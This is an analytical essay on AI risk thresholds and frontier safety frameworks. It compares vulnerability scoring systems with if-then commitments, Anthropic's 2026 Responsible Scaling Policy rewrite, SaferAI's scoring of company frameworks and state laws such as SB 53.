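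- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would a successful attack give partial or total control?

These questions have only 16 possible combinations of answers. For the most dangerous combinations, an agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether attackers have already used it. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the next major upgrade.

It is too early to know whether this works better. The deadlines will not apply to agencies in every case until about 7 December 2026. One security executive also asked who would make sure that agencies carry out real assessments.

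### What carries over to AI

People assessing AI risk would probably disagree with one another as CVSS raters do. Most CVSS metrics offer two or three answers, yet experienced people still chose different ones. AI designations depend on vaguer judgements, such as whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. Such disagreement would add to the testing errors that already put models in the wrong sub-level. Developers could measure this disagreement by giving the same test results to two groups of assessors, then asking both groups again nine months later without new evidence.

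A detailed scorecard also gives assessors more ways to reach the result they want. One of Wunder's participants thought a flaw deserved a Low score and arbitrarily chose the Physical attack vector to get it. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could make several such small adjustments, each of which looked reasonable by itself.

EPSS's record applies much less well to AI risk, because it depends on frequent outcomes. Suppose 100,000 vulnerabilities each have a forecast 1 percent chance of being attacked within a month. If the forecasts are right and the attacks are independent, attackers will target about 1,000 of them, give or take about 60. If the true rate were 2 percent, the error would be obvious almost immediately.

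Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. If each model has an independent probability *p* of causing one in a year of use, the chance of seeing none in *n* model-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. If fifty models ran for a year without a catastrophe, that would rule out only risks above about 6 percent a year per model. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without one. By then, the models would have changed so much that the early data would be weak evidence about the latest ones.

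Developers can still check forecasts of more common events, such as fraud or successful jailbreaks. The shared jailbreak rating that OpenAI is working on with other companies could include the probability that outsiders will defeat a given filter within 30 days. After a few hundred forecasts, anyone with the results could see whether the probabilities were roughly right. But accurate forecasts of common attacks would not validate an estimate for a rare catastrophe, because the people most likely to cause one may have different aims and methods from ordinary criminals, as the low scores for substation equipment illustrate.

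## Clear commitments compared with fine-grained scores

A US agency that answers CISA's four questions about a software flaw knows its deadline for fixing it, but a CVSS score of 7.8 doesn't set a deadline by itself. AI developers face a similar trade-off. A fine-grained score describes a model better than "High" does, but outsiders may care more about what the company has to do next. They can learn that from an if-then commitment, which ties a stated action to a stated capability. These commitments are easiest to write and check when there are only a few levels.

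### A line fixed in advance

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, argued for them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the "if" is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, with a substantial chance of success. He suggests this might mean a chance above 10 percent for a college-educated person without deep expertise who has $50,000 and six months.

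The "then" allows the developer to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and requires it to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

With these details, testers can describe an experiment that would settle the question. They would give people of this kind the model and basic equipment, give a control group only the equipment, and compare how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run this experiment with real weapons, but testers know what their simpler tests should approximate.

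A fixed line also helps the company plan. If it expects a model to cross the line in two years, it knows when the protections have to be ready and can hire accordingly. Competitors can match the commitment, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did follow Anthropic with similar frameworks. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can support the same commitment, because those who expect no danger for decades also expect the commitment to require little beyond testing.

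The first frameworks differed in how firmly they committed a company to a specific response when a model reached a given level. Anthropic and OpenAI attached safeguards or a pause to particular levels. Google DeepMind listed critical levels and possible safeguards but would decide case by case how to match them, so outsiders could predict much less about what it would do.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long. He hoped companies would test the commitments in practice and regulators would then turn the workable ones into rules, perhaps in as little as two years.

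### The pressure to stay below the line

A threshold is useful only if people can tell whether a model has crossed it. Nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still could not show whether the risk in biology was low or high. Karnofsky concluded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

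Fixed lines also create cliff effects, in which a tiny difference in a score has a huge consequence. Suppose a company may release a model that scores 59 but must wait a year to release one that scores 61, and the delay would cost it $5 billion. The two models are practically identical, but the company has a strong financial incentive to prefer the lower score.

It can get that score without falsifying anything. Suppose the model's true score is 62, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2, and there are five defensible ways to run the test. Each has a 16 percent chance of giving a result below 60. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one result falls below 60 is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 percent. Choosing one method beforehand would reduce that chance to 16 percent.

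Anthropic's policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it had declared that a model had reached its upper thresholds for weapons or AI research. Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025, says he saw "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he led the work on the new policy, so he is not a neutral judge.

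A company can also make a commitment it later cannot keep. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the upper thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it almost as severely. Preparing for ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but preparing for ASL-4 seemed to mean either trying long shots or making gradual improvements and hoping the deadline was far off.

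### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

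| | Policy of May 2025 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | No training or deployment | A promised delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| A model can help make known weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards or better |
| A model dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Security research, central logs and checks of models' goals; security near RAND's level 4 is only an industry recommendation |
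| Later, more dangerous models | Higher ASLs, largely undefined | No predefined ASLs; developers should make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk |
| Future safety work | Required safeguards | Public goals, with reports on progress |

In one of the two situations, Anthropic has a clear lead in automated research. In the other, every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic would have to match their safeguards and delay until it did. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but it does not necessarily promise to delay.

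These promises depend on strong evidence about other companies' models and safeguards, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Since April, the company has also said it might pause in other cases. In its July version, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. That is reassuring, but outsiders still can't tell when to expect a pause.

The old promise also had exceptions, and Williams and Freund trace how they grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. So the commitments were already conditional in principle, but the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might have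 lowered if competitors did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

### Why it made the change

Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism.

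Anthropic also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. RAND describes its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

It could also have kept the old promise until it needed the exception. Karnofsky rejected this because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans. He also thought using the exception at the last moment would alarm nobody and show other developers that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient.

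### What critics and defenders dispute

The strongest criticism is that people had relied on the promise to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, and before it had to break the promise. But he argues that Anthropic still broke promises, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. In his view, there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". That fairly describes what happened to the promise to pause, but it is too sweeping, since Anthropic still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections and publishing Risk Reports.

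In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

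Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They value the new reports and goals, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

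Much of the dispute depends on what a pause would have achieved. Williams and Freund think it could have been a credible signal that pushed others to act. Karnofsky thinks that, with such ambiguous evidence, most people would have seen it as a false alarm, and some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity. Anthropic never paused under the old promise, so its record can't show which view is right.

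There is a little evidence for Karnofsky's claim that milder consequences make a company more candid. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated research threshold, based partly on a forecast. Under the 2025 policy, the nearest equivalent would have required ASL-4 security, which would have given Anthropic a strong reason to wait for more evidence. This is only one case, and Anthropic was also making disclosures to investors at the time.

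Karnofsky's own account also contains some of the best evidence for fixed lines. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons without a policy very much like the old one. The work involved many departments, which had to run the filters in products, handle complaints about false alarms, decide on exemptions and coordinate with partners. A publicly declared goal gave busy people a reason to cooperate. ASL-3 was also a fixed line, but Anthropic could meet its requirements. The problem with the upper thresholds seems to have been less that they were fixed in advance than that they carried consequences Anthropic could not or would not accept.

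### How vague the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by SaferAI, suggests that most companies never made very clear commitments. SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

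For each criterion, a company could score from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for exemplary treatment. Statements worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more checked the results for consistency.

The median was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Some of the best practices came from companies behind the frontier. For example, G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits in a framework that SaferAI helped write. The researchers caution that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

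Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions, including pausing development. The researchers concluded that this wording makes it hard for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

Some revisions removed commitments or made them vaguer. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but it had dropped that commitment by August. Google DeepMind once gave twice the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. It later replaced this with a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", without a number.

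The researchers scored what companies had written, not whether the companies did it or whether their thresholds were sensible. They used Anthropic's 2025 policy, so the company's 34 percent score doesn't reflect the rewrite. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little, since the steps on the scoring scale are at least 10 points wide. Like most fine-grained scores, these help readers compare companies and find gaps, but to learn what Anthropic would do about a dangerous model, readers still have to read its policy.

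### What state laws can enforce

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require frontier developers to create and publish safety frameworks. Under SB 53, the framework must also cover models used only inside the company, and a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

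A developer that publishes nothing is therefore easy to catch. After that, much depends on its wording. Suppose a Californian developer releases a dangerous model after writing one of these sentences in its framework:

- "We may consider delaying a release if risks appear unacceptable." The state would struggle to show a violation, since the developer can say that it considered a delay.
- "We will not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk." The state could bring experts to argue that the safeguards were too weak, and the developer could bring others to disagree.
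- "We will not release a model that scores 60 or more until an outside team finds that at most 1 in 100 misuse attempts succeeds." The state would need only two test results.

The law thus puts the most careful writer at the greatest risk of a fine, so companies have a reason to prefer the first sentence. The fine is also small compared with what a company might gain. In the earlier example, avoiding a year's delay was worth $5 billion, or 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. A clear violation could still harm the company far more through its reputation than through the fine.

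Outsiders also have to check which document contains the promise. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. California may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

### Detailed scores with a few fixed lines

A developer could combine detail with commitment by publishing detailed scores, attaching required actions to only a few of them, and adopting a rule for changing those actions.

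The published scores would include the model's capability, the strength of its safeguards and the range of uncertainty, along with any estimate of expected harm. Most changes in them would have no automatic consequence. The actions might depend on the upper end of the capability range:

| Upper end of the range | Required before release |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Publish the scores |
| 60 to 79 | Also have an outside team confirm that at most 1 in 100 misuse attempts succeeds |
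| 80 or higher | Also pass an outside review of weight security and get the board's approval |

Williams and Freund suggest board approval of this kind as a commitment that Anthropic could easily have added. If a model scores 72, with a range from 68 to 76, it clearly needs the outside test. If its successor scores 75, with a range from 71 to 79, readers learn that capability is rising and is close to the next threshold, but the developer's duties clearly stay the same. If the successor scores 77, with a range from 73 to 81, it needs everything in the last row.

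This makes the cliffs smaller but doesn't remove them. If crossing a line leads to an outside test that might take weeks, a developer has much less reason to manipulate a score than if it led to a year's delay. The developer would also have to choose its test method in advance, for the reason given earlier. Where risk estimates are good enough, the lines could instead mark risk tiers defined by expected harm.

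The rule for changing a line matters because any line may turn out to be a mistake. Karnofsky worries, for example, that the ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to focus on preventing theft of its model weights and neglect less glamorous security work. Under Anthropic's current rule, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. This creates a good public record, but the company could still move a line on the day a model reaches it.

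A stricter rule could let a developer strengthen a commitment immediately but require 90 days' notice and published reasons before weakening one. The weaker version would not apply to models already in testing. Outsiders could decide whether a change weakens a commitment by checking whether any model or event that would have triggered the old version would not trigger the new one.

Anthropic's July revision shows how this would work. The company clarified that it would not consider its research threshold met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway improvement, which was a reasonable argument for the change. But if the old wording covered the excluded case, the revision narrowed the threshold and would have needed notice. Anthropic revised its policy often in 2026,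 so a 90-day wait would have been a real constraint. In an emergency, a developer could shorten the wait by publicly declaring an exception and explaining why.

The hybrid would not enable a company to provide safeguards that are beyond its ability. If a model needs protection from the most capable states, a single company can honestly promise only the part it can deliver. The rest would have to come from governments or from agreements between companies.

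### Can an outsider predict the response?

A simple test of any designation is whether an outsider could say beforehand what a given result obliges the company to do.

| Result | What an outsider could predict |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: still High after safeguards | No release until safeguards bring the score down to Medium |
| OpenAI, 2025: High | No public release until OpenAI judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
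| Anthropic, 2026: research threshold met | Planned security and monitoring work and a report with outside review; a promised delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Anthropic, 2026: risk raised from "very low" to "low" | No particular action |
| OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss | Nothing yet, because OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be |

OpenAI's 2023 rule is the clearest commitment, although OpenAI decided for itself when a model's risk had come down to Medium. Readers learn more about the danger from the ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports than they did from OpenAI's levels, but Anthropic has not committed to any particular action if a rating changes. Attaching an action to one of the ratings would create such a commitment, whereas adding more grades between "very low" and "low" would not.

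A predictable response can still be wrong. xAI's numerical limit on answers to restricted questions is easy to check, but the company could meet it even if its model gave dangerous help that the questions didn't cover.
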